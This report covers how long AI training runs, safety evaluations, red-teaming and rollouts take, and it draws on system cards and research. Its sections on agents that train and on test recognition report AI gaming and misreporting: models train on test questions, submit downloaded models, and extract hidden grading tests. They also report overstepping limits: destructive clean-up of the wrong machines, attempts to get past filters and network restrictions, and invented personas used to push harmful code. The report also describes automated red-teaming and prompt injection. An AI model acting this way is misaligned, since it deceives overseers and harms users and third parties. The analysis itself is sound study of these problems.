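A common approximation for the number of steps is

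*S* = *S*₀(1 + *B*₀/*B*),

where *B* is the number of attempts in a batch, *S*₀ is the number of steps a noiseless run would need, and *B*₀ is the batch size at which noise doubles that number. If *S*₀ is 500 and *B*₀ is 1,000, a batch of 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 steps and a batch of 4,000 needs 625. The larger batch saves 37.5% of the steps but requires two and a half times as many attempts in all. No batch, however large, gets the run below 500 steps.

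The best public evidence on large runs comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent over 400,000 chip-hours comparing training methods and combined the best into one they call ScaleRL. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. They fitted its pass rate on problems held back from training with the curve

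*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*b*).

In this formula, *C* is the chip-hours spent so far, *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, and *A* is the pass rate the model would eventually reach. *C*ₘ is the chip-hours needed to produce half of the total improvement, and *b* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Raising the batch from 768 attempts to 2,048 increased *C*ₘ from 2,542 chip-hours to 10,909, so the model improved more slowly for the same computing power. But its eventual pass rate rose from 61% to 64.5%, more than the 2-point margin of error. A developer may therefore want large batches to get a better final model, even if they don't shorten the run.

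### Training on slightly old data

Developers avoid much of the waiting with asynchronous training, in which some chips generate attempts continuously while others use the finished attempts to update the weights. In the ScaleRL runs, 64 of the 80 chips generated attempts and 16 did the updates. A slow attempt no longer holds up the others, but by the time it finishes, the model has changed, so it is no longer on-policy data.

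Suppose the developer refuses to train on data more than *k* versions old. An attempt that starts with version 1 must then contribute, at the latest, to the update that turns version 1 + *k* into the next one. That makes *k* + 1 updates, and together they can't take less time than the attempt itself. If every update includes some of the longest attempts, the whole run therefore takes at least

*S* × *L* / (*k* + 1).

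The table applies this to the two examples.

| Oldest data allowed (*k*) | 1,000 steps, 64,000-token attempts | 500 steps, eight-hour attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 versions | 7.4 days | 167 days |
| 1 | 3.7 days | 83 days |
| 4 | 1.5 days | 33 days |
| 8 | 20 hours | 18.5 days |
| 23 | 7 hours | 7 days |

Extra chips become useful again here. To reach the times in the *k* = 8 row, the cluster has to work on nine batches at once, which takes up to nine times as many chips as finishing each batch before starting the next.

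The cost is that the developer learns from what an older model did. To correct for this, training software usually multiplies each action's influence by the ratio

*π*(new) / *π*(old),

the probability that the current model would do the same thing divided by the probability that the old one would. An action the current model is twice as likely to take counts double. As the two versions drift apart, some ratios become enormous and a handful of actions can dominate an update, so developers cap them. The cap keeps training stable but makes the correction inexact.

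Training on moderately old data seems to do little damage. Khatri and colleagues found that limiting its age to four or eight model versions worked equally well. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight without it becoming unstable, and a small one for 6,000 updates at a lag of four. In another test, their method averaged 38.0 on five benchmarks, against 36.3 in published results for methods that wait for every attempt, and used half as many attempts. Since the methods also differ in other ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of old data.

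*DORA* (2026), which describes another asynchronous training system, claims that old data does almost no harm. Attempts by the current version of the model succeeded 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for attempts one version old. But the older attempts were more often at hard problems, which take longer to answer, so the model is more likely to have changed by the time the answer is ready. On problems of equal difficulty the gap vanished, as expected when the model improves by only about 0.1% per step. This comparison does not measure whether a model learns as much from older attempts.

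*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) is more cautious, and says that learning becomes harder and less efficient as the delay grows. The number of steps *S* would then increase with *k*. If a lag of eight meant 20% more steps, the run with eight-hour attempts would take 22 days instead of 18.5, still far less than 167. The lag would stop saving time only if old data made the run need nine times as many steps.

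To finish that run in a week, a developer would have to accept data 23 versions old, nearly three times the largest lag in these experiments. A different kind of training might make this possible. Evolution strategies make many slightly altered copies of a model, score each copy on a set of tasks, and move the weights towards the alterations that scored best. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that this method works well with old results, without any correction. The experiments used a simulated online shop, where an agent searches for products and buys one, so they are weak evidence about eight-hour engineering tasks.

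A developer could also discard attempts that are too old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that this may remove the hardest problems in particular, because they take longest. The model would then train mostly on what it can do quickly. The paper separates the age an attempt gains while it runs from the age it gains while it waits to be used. Better scheduling can remove the age gained while waiting without losing any hard problems, but the age gained while running depends on how long the attempt lasts.

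### Making attempts shorter

In the ScaleRL runs, the chips switched to the new weights partway through an attempt. The model continued from where it was, using stored calculations that the old weights had produced for the earlier text. If eight updates happen during an attempt, its first tokens are eight versions old when it finishes, its last ones are fresh, and the average age is about four. Khatri and colleagues think this is why the method learned more from the same computing power than one that generates a large batch and then makes several updates from it. But the attempt still has to finish before it can be scored, so if the limit *k* applies to the oldest tokens, the minimum length of the run is unchanged.

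Stopping attempts early does reduce *L*. Khatri and colleagues usually interrupted the model after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens of thinking and made it give an answer. Raising the limit to about 32,000 tokens increased the eventual pass rate from 61% to 64.5%, but the model then needed 11,272 chip-hours to make half of its total improvement, compared with 2,542 under the shorter limit. Starting with a short limit and raising it later might give some of the faster early progress and some of the higher final pass rate.

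Another way is to start each new attempt partway through. *E³-Orch* (2026) saves points at which the model made a decision and tries alternatives from there. Training took 36.2 hours, 11% less than the 40.6 hours for a different method that ran every attempt from the beginning, though some of the saving may come from other differences between the two methods. A developer can also stop an attempt early and use an AI grader's prediction of the outcome, but such predictions are hardest to make when success depends on the last hour of work.

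Faster generation would help every run with long attempts. Developers can give each attempt a larger share of a chip, which costs more, or have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once. The second method needn't reduce quality, because the large model rejects drafts it wouldn't have produced. But agents also spend time waiting for programs to compile and tests to finish. If an eight-hour attempt is two hours of writing and six of waiting, doubling the model's speed only shortens it to seven hours.

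### How long published runs took

The leading AI companies rarely publish how many chips, steps and hours their runs take, so the most detailed recent figures come from research on smaller models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports several runs on up to 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports much smaller runs. The table compares some of these with the largest ScaleRL run. The hours for the ScaleRL run are its 100,000 chip-hours divided by 80 chips, assuming all 80 were in use throughout.

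| Run | Model's weights | Chips | Steps | Hours | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, reasoning | 7 billion | 32 H100 | 6,000 | 19 | 11 seconds |
| Same, reasoning | 32 billion | 256 H100 | 8,000 | 44 | 20 seconds |
| Same, coding agent | 32 billion | 256 H100 | 4,000 | 16 | 14 seconds |
| *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* | 9 billion | 6 for training | 200 | 23 | 7 minutes |
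| Khatri and colleagues, mathematics | 8 billion | 80 GB200 | 7,400 | 1,250 | 10 minutes |

The coding agent's training steps could take 14 seconds only because its attempts were short or its data came from old versions of the model. If no data was more than eight versions old, each attempt lasted at most about two minutes. The run is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to train an agent that works for hours.

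Two other runs in *Correctness vs Efficiency* show the trade-off between the number of steps and sequence length. One took 4,000 steps with sequences of up to 131,000 tokens, and the other took 8,000 steps with sequences of up to 64,000. Both finished in about 18 hours on the same number of chips.

The ScaleRL run took 52 days mainly because it had only 80 chips. Its attempts were short enough that more chips would have made it much faster. A 14,000-token attempt takes about 140 seconds at 100 tokens a second, so 7,400 training steps need only 12 days even if every step waits for the slowest attempt. They need about 32 hours if the model can train on attempts generated by a version of itself up to eight versions old. Getting close to 32 hours would take over 3,000 chips, which a large AI company could easily spare.

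A developer in a hurry could also have stopped sooner. According to the fitted curve, the model had made half its total improvement in less than six days and 93% in 26. The second half of the run added less than 5%. Khatri and colleagues could predict this from the first half, so a developer can decide partway through whether the rest of the run is worth the time.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, is the best-known older example. Khatri and colleagues report that its reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That is just over eight days on 512 chips. The share has grown a great deal in later models, and they report that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

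Runs on larger models appear to take days or weeks. A sample task from OpenRSI, an open research community building tests for AI research agents, needs 20,864 H100-hours to post-train a Qwen model whose name indicates 122 billion weights. That takes about three and a half days on 256 chips. Cursor's supplier gave a figure of 5 to 15 minutes per step for simulated training, at which 1,000 steps take between 3.5 and 10 days. Small models can take nearly as long on very few chips. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), training models of 7 to 8 billion weights took 60 to 72 hours on four chips.

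### What automation removes from a run

These figures are for runs that worked. A run can also crash or go wrong, which loses time until someone notices, finds the cause and restarts it from a checkpoint. AI agents can already do much of this work. From August to mid-October 2026, they succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

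Suppose a week-long run stops three times and waits five hours for an engineer each time. An agent that immediately fixed 79% of these stops would save about 12 hours. That is useful, but it shortens the run by only about 6%, and a company with engineers on duty around the clock would save less. Engineers would also still need to be on call, because if a run has five independent problems and the agent has a 79% chance of handling each one, someone would have to step in during 69% of such runs.

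Software can easily monitor some warning signs of a failing run. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually broke down when the model hit its length limit in 10% to 15% of its attempts. Fixing the problem can be harder. With one training method, performance suddenly collapsed in the middle of several runs. Returning to an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-weight model, but a larger one remained unstable however often they restarted it, and they recommend a different method.

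Agents were weakest at writing the code that runs models for users, where their success rate was much lower, at 25%. Similar code generates the training attempts in reinforcement learning, and its speed helps determine *L*, so improving it is one of the few engineering jobs that could shorten every step of a run.

On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices could explain part of the gain. Approval can take time even when an agent does all the technical work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions a case at Anthropic in which Claude found and repaired the fault in a broken pipeline, tested the repair,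 then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

Setting up a run means choosing the tasks, the rewards and dozens of technical settings. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* describes a test of whether agents can do all of this alone. An agent gets a base model with 1 to 4 billion weights, one H100 and ten hours, and must improve the model as much as it can, using any form of post-training. The score is an average over four base models and seven benchmarks.

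*PostTrainBench* originally reported a score of 23.2% for the best agent, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. The gap isn't a fair measure of skill, because those developers had whole teams and far more than the agent's ten hours on one chip. An agent could beat them when the goal was narrow. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small Gemma models to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for the official version.

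Newer models still fall well short of doing the whole job. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 models on 45 tasks from AI research and development. Each score is the percentage of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible result that an agent closed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. These scores understate the models' ability, because the best possible result can be 100% accuracy or zero loss, which human researchers may not be able to reach either.

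Large runs also leave much less room for trial and error than these tests. The OpenRSI task uses about 2,000 times as much computing power as a PostTrainBench attempt, so an agent can't try twenty settings and keep the best. It has to predict from small experiments what will work at full size, and Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better in small experiments can do worse in long runs. Nathan Lambert's *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) still lists the design of such experiments among the field's badly neglected questions. Each of the larger ScaleRL comparisons used 16,000 chip-hours, or more than eight days on 80 chips. A developer can run many of these comparisons at the same time, well before the main run, so they don't delay the new model unless it needs a new method.

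Agents that run training also cheat. In PostTrainBench, some trained their model on the test questions, and some downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own. Either trick produces a high score quickly, so a developer that leaves post-training to agents has to evaluate the new checkpoint with tests the agents could not see.

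## Evaluation and red-teaming: which tests machines can run and which wait on people

After training, the developer has to test whether the new checkpoint is better than the old one and safe enough to release. Machines can run many of the tests within a day, but others depend on biologists, professional red-teamers or government scientists, who need days or weeks however fast the model is. How long testing delays release depends mainly on which human-run tests the developer repeats for each version and whether people can start them before training ends.

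The table gives typical examples, mostly from system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that developers publish with a new model.

| Test | How long it takes | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of separate questions | An hour or two | Computing power |
| Agents attacking software with known flaws | Up to 6 hours | The slowest attempt |
| Agents working on a biology problem | Up to 24 hours | The slowest attempt |
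| Planning exercise for biologists | 16 hours, plus grading | People |
| Red-teaming by an outside firm | 16 to 100 hours of work | People |
| Evaluation by an outside institute | 3 working days to 3 weeks | People and the release date |
| Laboratory trial with novices | 8 weeks | People and living cells |

### Tests that machines run alone

Tests made up of independent questions are the quickest to run, because no question has to wait for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how well a model can control the wording of its own reasoning, with over 13,000 tasks. If each task takes five minutes and 1,000 run at once, the test takes about 65 minutes. Doubling the number of chips would roughly halve that.

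An agent test takes at least as long as its longest attempt. In ExploitGym, which Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5, an agent has 2 or 6 hours to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In another hacking test, Anthropic raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12 so that a model thinking at length wouldn't run out of time before it ran out of turns. Some biology tasks for Claude Mythos 5 had a 24-hour limit, according to Anthropic's system card of June 2026.

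Long attempts delay a test much less than they delay training, because training has to wait for attempts to finish many times and a test only once. With enough chips, a test made up of eight-hour attempts takes eight hours, while the training run in the earlier example took weeks even with slightly old data.

A test takes longer if one round depends on the results of another. In one of the biology tests, Anthropic gave each model eight reports on earlier attempts and asked it to improve on them. Every model got the same reports, written by Claude Mythos Preview, to keep the comparison fair. This also meant the new model didn't have to complete a first round of its own.

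As models take on longer work, testers need longer tasks. METR's main set has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this length is the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs. A model might do a week's human work in a few hours, so a test with week-long tasks could still finish in a day.

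Preparing such a test is slower. If a task is supposed to take an expert two weeks, timing even one expert takes two weeks. As with training environments, testers can do this in advance if they foresee which tasks they will need.

### Tests with experts and novices

Some risks depend on what a person can do with a model's help, so testers have to watch people use it. To test whether Mythos 5 could replace rare specialists, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist did better than all three pairs with a specialist. The judges estimated that a plan like these would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

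AI therefore made this human test much shorter, but only for people who had the AI. A control group without it would have needed more than three months. The judges' estimate is quicker to get but less reliable.

People also do worse work when they hurry. In February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff became worried that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. They offered to stay up all night and finish the extra tests in 72 hours, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. Amodei told them they wouldn't do a good job that way. The tests took almost a week and showed the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared. The release came slightly late.

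The slowest tests measure what novices can do in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a controlled trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus.

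Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

More participants would have made this answer more precise. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to detect a doubling from 6% to 12%, more than four times as many as took part. But adding people wouldn't have shortened the trial, because the participants all worked at the same time. Longer days might have saved some weeks, but they wouldn't have made the cells grow faster.

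No developer could fit such a trial into a 60-day release interval and still have time to act on the result. GPT-5 came out six weeks after this trial started. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Developers can use a trial like this to estimate how much AI helps novices and to check how well quicker tests predict that help, but they can't use it to decide whether a particular new version is safe to release.

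### How long outside evaluators get

Developers also give some models to outside organisations to test before release. The table shows how long these evaluators had, where this is public. The figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who collected them from system cards and evaluators' reports with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some by hand.

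| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
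| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The table doesn't establish a trend because the evaluators do different work, but most had much less than the minimum of 20 business days that the EU's code of practice recommends for most testing methods and serious risks. METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which just meets that standard, though METR's evaluation took three of those weeks.

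Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before its release. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

Evaluators sometimes get no access to a model before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute may test it later, but its findings would come too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

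After Claude Fable 5 was released, several organisations couldn't fully evaluate it, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, because its safeguards blocked some test questions or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic keeps users' prompts for 30 days.

### The April 2025 report on OpenAI's testing

The best-known complaint about short testing appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months, but testers had only days to evaluate o3, then its newest reasoning model, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that one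 tester called the haste "reckless" and said that more powerful models needed more caution.

The sources also complained about which tests OpenAI ran. The company had promised to train special versions of its models to see how dangerous they could become, for instance in biology. This requires suitable data, further training and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only for older, less capable models. The safety report on o3-mini, for example, included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

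A former technical employee added that OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints and then released a different version, which the employee called bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* partly supports the company's reply, reporting that most evaluations used the final model. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's updated policy on dangerous capabilities.

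Comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the change, because six months was the whole testing period for GPT-4, while a few days was the time some testers had with o3. Another tester, METR, had three weeks with o3. The difference is still large, and OpenAI may have learned to do the same tests faster or may have been doing fewer of them.

Whether testers can do the same work in less time depends on how they find problems. Suppose one team would need *T* days on average to discover a certain flaw, with the same chance of success every day. If *k* teams search independently for *t* days, the chance that at least one finds it is

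1 − e^(−*kt*/*T*).

If a flaw takes one team an average of 60 days to find, that team has a 95% chance of finding it in six months but only an 11% chance in a week. Ten teams would have a 69% chance in a week, and 26 teams would have about a 95% chance. A 60-day average is plausible. A person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

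AI can do the work of extra teams when testing means trying many attacks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. On 10,000 chips, that search would take less than three days. Extra teams help less when testers need each result to decide what to try next, or when someone has to design an experiment first, as Apollo would have had to do.

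OpenAI's shorter schedule probably reflected both faster testing and less testing. Automation can explain why a test took days instead of months. The best evidence that the newer models received less testing is that OpenAI didn't run the specially trained versions at all, which automation can't explain.

### Red-teaming by machine

In Anthropic's automated red-teaming, a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests plays a human attacker. It may call the target 400 times, can see which requests the safeguards blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The goal might be to encrypt a victim's files inside a sealed-off test computer, and a program checks whether the attack worked. If each call takes a minute, a 400-call session takes less than seven hours, and thousands of sessions can run at once.

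OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red for red-teaming. It practises against other models through reinforcement learning and is particularly good at prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or document so that an agent reading it obeys the attacker. OpenAI also has a fixed set of known prompt injections for agents connected to outside services, but this test can no longer show which model is safer because both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, resisted practically all of the attacks. An attacker that keeps inventing new attacks can still reveal differences in safety between models.

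Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 allows a small comparison between people and machines. Outside firms attacked the model's safeguards against hacking, all working on the same example tasks.

| Attacker | Effort | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| People at Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | 1 |
| People at 10a Labs | About 16 hours | 0 |
| 10a Labs' automated attacker | Not stated | 0 |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 150 attempts per task | 0 |

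The one successful attack shows that safeguards can withstand every automated attack and still have a hole that a person can find. This may be partly because Anthropic attacks its own safeguards with AI and fixes the holes it finds, leaving those that AI tends to miss. But one success is far too little to show that people are better red-teamers, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the automated attackers ran. It also doesn't expect the trick behind the success to work on other tasks.

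A hundred hours of work needn't delay a release by much, because five people could do it in two and a half days, if the firm has that many who are skilled enough. Developers can also keep searching after release, as OpenAI does with its automated red-teaming.

Developers also use AI to look for unprovoked bad behaviour. An auditing agent simulates many situations, playing the users and the tools, and another model scores how the tested model behaved. Opus 5 got the best overall result so far in Anthropic's automated audit. When Anthropic's own staff used the model, monitoring still caught it trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions, though in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. An audit can find such behaviour sooner than ordinary use if it includes the situations that trigger it, but someone has to think of those situations.

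### False alarms in automated audits

OpenAI avoids some of this guesswork by taking past ChatGPT conversations with the old model, having the new model write a new final reply, and using an AI judge to label the results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its policy on harassment.

At such low rates, even a very accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable replies, then in 100,000 replies it would flag about 100 acceptable ones and at most 9 real violations. A person spending five minutes on each flagged reply would need about nine hours to find the real violations of this one policy.

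OpenAI runs the same simulation with the old model and compares the results, so the false alarms largely cancel out. But the false alarms still make real changes harder to see. If real violations in this example doubled, flagged replies would rise by only about 8%.

Chance produces further false alarms. OpenAI treats a change as significant if the probability of seeing one that large by chance is below 10%, and it doesn't adjust for the number of behaviours it checks. If it checked 20 and none had really changed, about two would still be flagged. This is sensible for a first search, where missing a problem is worse than checking a false alarm, but someone then has to check each flagged change.

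OpenAI tested the simulation's accuracy by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with what that model had actually done. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have done work it hadn't. That is accurate enough to detect that a problem has become three times as common, but not that it has risen by 20%.

Coding agents are harder to simulate, because their commands change files and another model has to make up the computer's responses. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to tell real records from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. In one case,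 Sol couldn't find three remote machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods can fail if the model detects that it is being tested, because it might behave well only during the test. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

On METR's standard setup, Sol also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. In one task it hid code in its intermediate answers to reveal the secret tests used to grade its work, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. In 2025, METR had seen o3 try to game its tests in 1–2% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*.

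The cheating made the measurement nearly useless. The table shows how Sol's estimated time horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. The difficulty was deciding which successes to count, and more computing power wouldn't have helped with that. When models cheat a lot, people have to examine the records of a test that took machines only hours to run.

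Developers have some ways to deal with models recognizing tests. OpenAI's simulations start from real conversations, which should give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Reading a model's reasoning can also reveal that it suspects a test, as long as the model doesn't learn to hide its thoughts. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 1.3% of cases when it reasoned at some length, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. So models can't yet control their reasoning very well, but they may be getting better at it.

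METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR would worry more about a later model that hardly misbehaved, since that model might have learned not to get caught. METR thinks ordinary tests before release can't rule out this possibility, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

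METR has begun to assess risks more broadly, in exercises that ran from February to March and August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An assessment on that schedule can go deeper than a test of one model and doesn't delay any release. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic Opus 5.5 during the second exercise, so its findings may come too late to affect a particular model.

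### Blind spots and failures nobody looked for

AI graders may miss mistakes they would make themselves. In ExploitGym, a judge decides whether the agent attacked the intended flaw or found another way in, and Anthropic used the same model as both agent and judge. The risk is small here because the agent must first obtain a secret code that proves its attack worked, and the test's designers had checked the judging method against experts' decisions. The risk is larger when the judge assesses honesty or the quality of advice and no program can check the answer. A different model might judge better, but if it learned from similar data, it may miss some of the same mistakes. Human labels for a small sample can correct for the judge's errors, as they can with graders used in training.

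A test also can't measure a failure that nobody has thought of. One form of misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI now checks for it automatically and found none in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also searched the simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The second result is much weaker evidence, since no one knows how many new kinds the search would miss.

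Testers who are free to explore can find things that a fixed test would miss. The UK AI Security Institute ran hacking tests with internet access and without the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. Ticong reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a genuine open-source project by making up people to persuade its maintainer, who turned the code down.

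This kind of testing can do harm, so it needs careful preparation. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests after the incident and tightened its containment and monitoring. Once people discover a kind of failure, automated tests can check every later version for it. In a newer simulation by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that these figures don't predict how the models behave in the real world.

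Some failures will still escape every test and appear only after release.

### When an old safety result still holds

A developer can avoid repeating most of the slow tests if the results for an earlier model also apply to the new one. METR took this approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. After testing GPT-5, it had concluded that small improvements to similar models were unlikely to make them dangerous through automating AI research or copying themselves out of human control. METR then judged that the new model was such an improvement, because its tool access, architecture and training incentives had not changed in ways that mattered to these risks. The assessment took two weeks instead of three.

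METR estimated the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. But the margin of error ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the true horizon could be twice as long as the estimate. Small changes can add up across versions, so it is safer to check whether the top of the margin of error reaches a dangerous level than to test only for a significant change from the previous version.

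Anthropic often assesses a model's safety by comparing it with a more capable one. If it has judged the more capable model safe enough, a weaker one with the same protections should be safe enough too. Anthropic may therefore skip human trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. In June 2026 it judged Sonnet 5 partly by comparison with its stronger models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and it did the same with Opus 5 in July. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so Anthropic had to test it directly.

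The weakness of this method is that a model that is less capable overall can still be better at something dangerous. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 5 got one step further than either Mythos model in a simulated attack on a defended network, although it completed fewer steps on average. Opus 5 also did slightly better than Mythos 5 on some of the biology tests. A developer should therefore compare the models separately on each dangerous skill. Automated tests can do this quickly, and people need to repeat their trial only if the new model may have overtaken the old one in the skill the trial measured.

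Results about behaviour are harder to reuse, because a less capable model isn't necessarily better behaved. Even a small amount of further training can change how often a model lies or exceeds its instructions. Developers have to test behaviour again for every checkpoint, but most of these tests are automated.

Human testers can also start before the model is finished. The experts who tested Mythos 5 mostly used an earlier version without the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic didn't directly compare it with the final model but expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities. The outside red-teamers also tested an earlier version of Opus 5. Testing early keeps the human tests from delaying the release, but it is the practice that the former OpenAI employee criticised. Running the automated tests on both versions would make early testing easier to defend, because a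 large difference in the results would show that the experts' findings don't apply to the final model.

Outsiders can struggle to tell which version of a model a developer tested. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 first says that all the tests of catastrophic risks used the final version, then explains that people generally worked with an earlier version in the biology tests.

When a model is updated very frequently, all results from human testing have to come from earlier versions. If a developer updated its model every five hours, as Cursor has done, the results of a 16-hour exercise would be at least three versions old when the experts finished. The results of an eight-week laboratory trial would be nearly 270 versions old.

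## Staged rollout: how much use it takes to find rare harms

Developers can only test for situations that somebody thought of or that came up with an earlier model. Some faults therefore appear only when large numbers of people use the new version. In a staged rollout, a small share of users gets the new version first, so a serious fault reaches fewer people before the developer can withdraw that version. How long the rollout takes depends on how rare a harm the developer wants to rule out.

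### From staff to everyone

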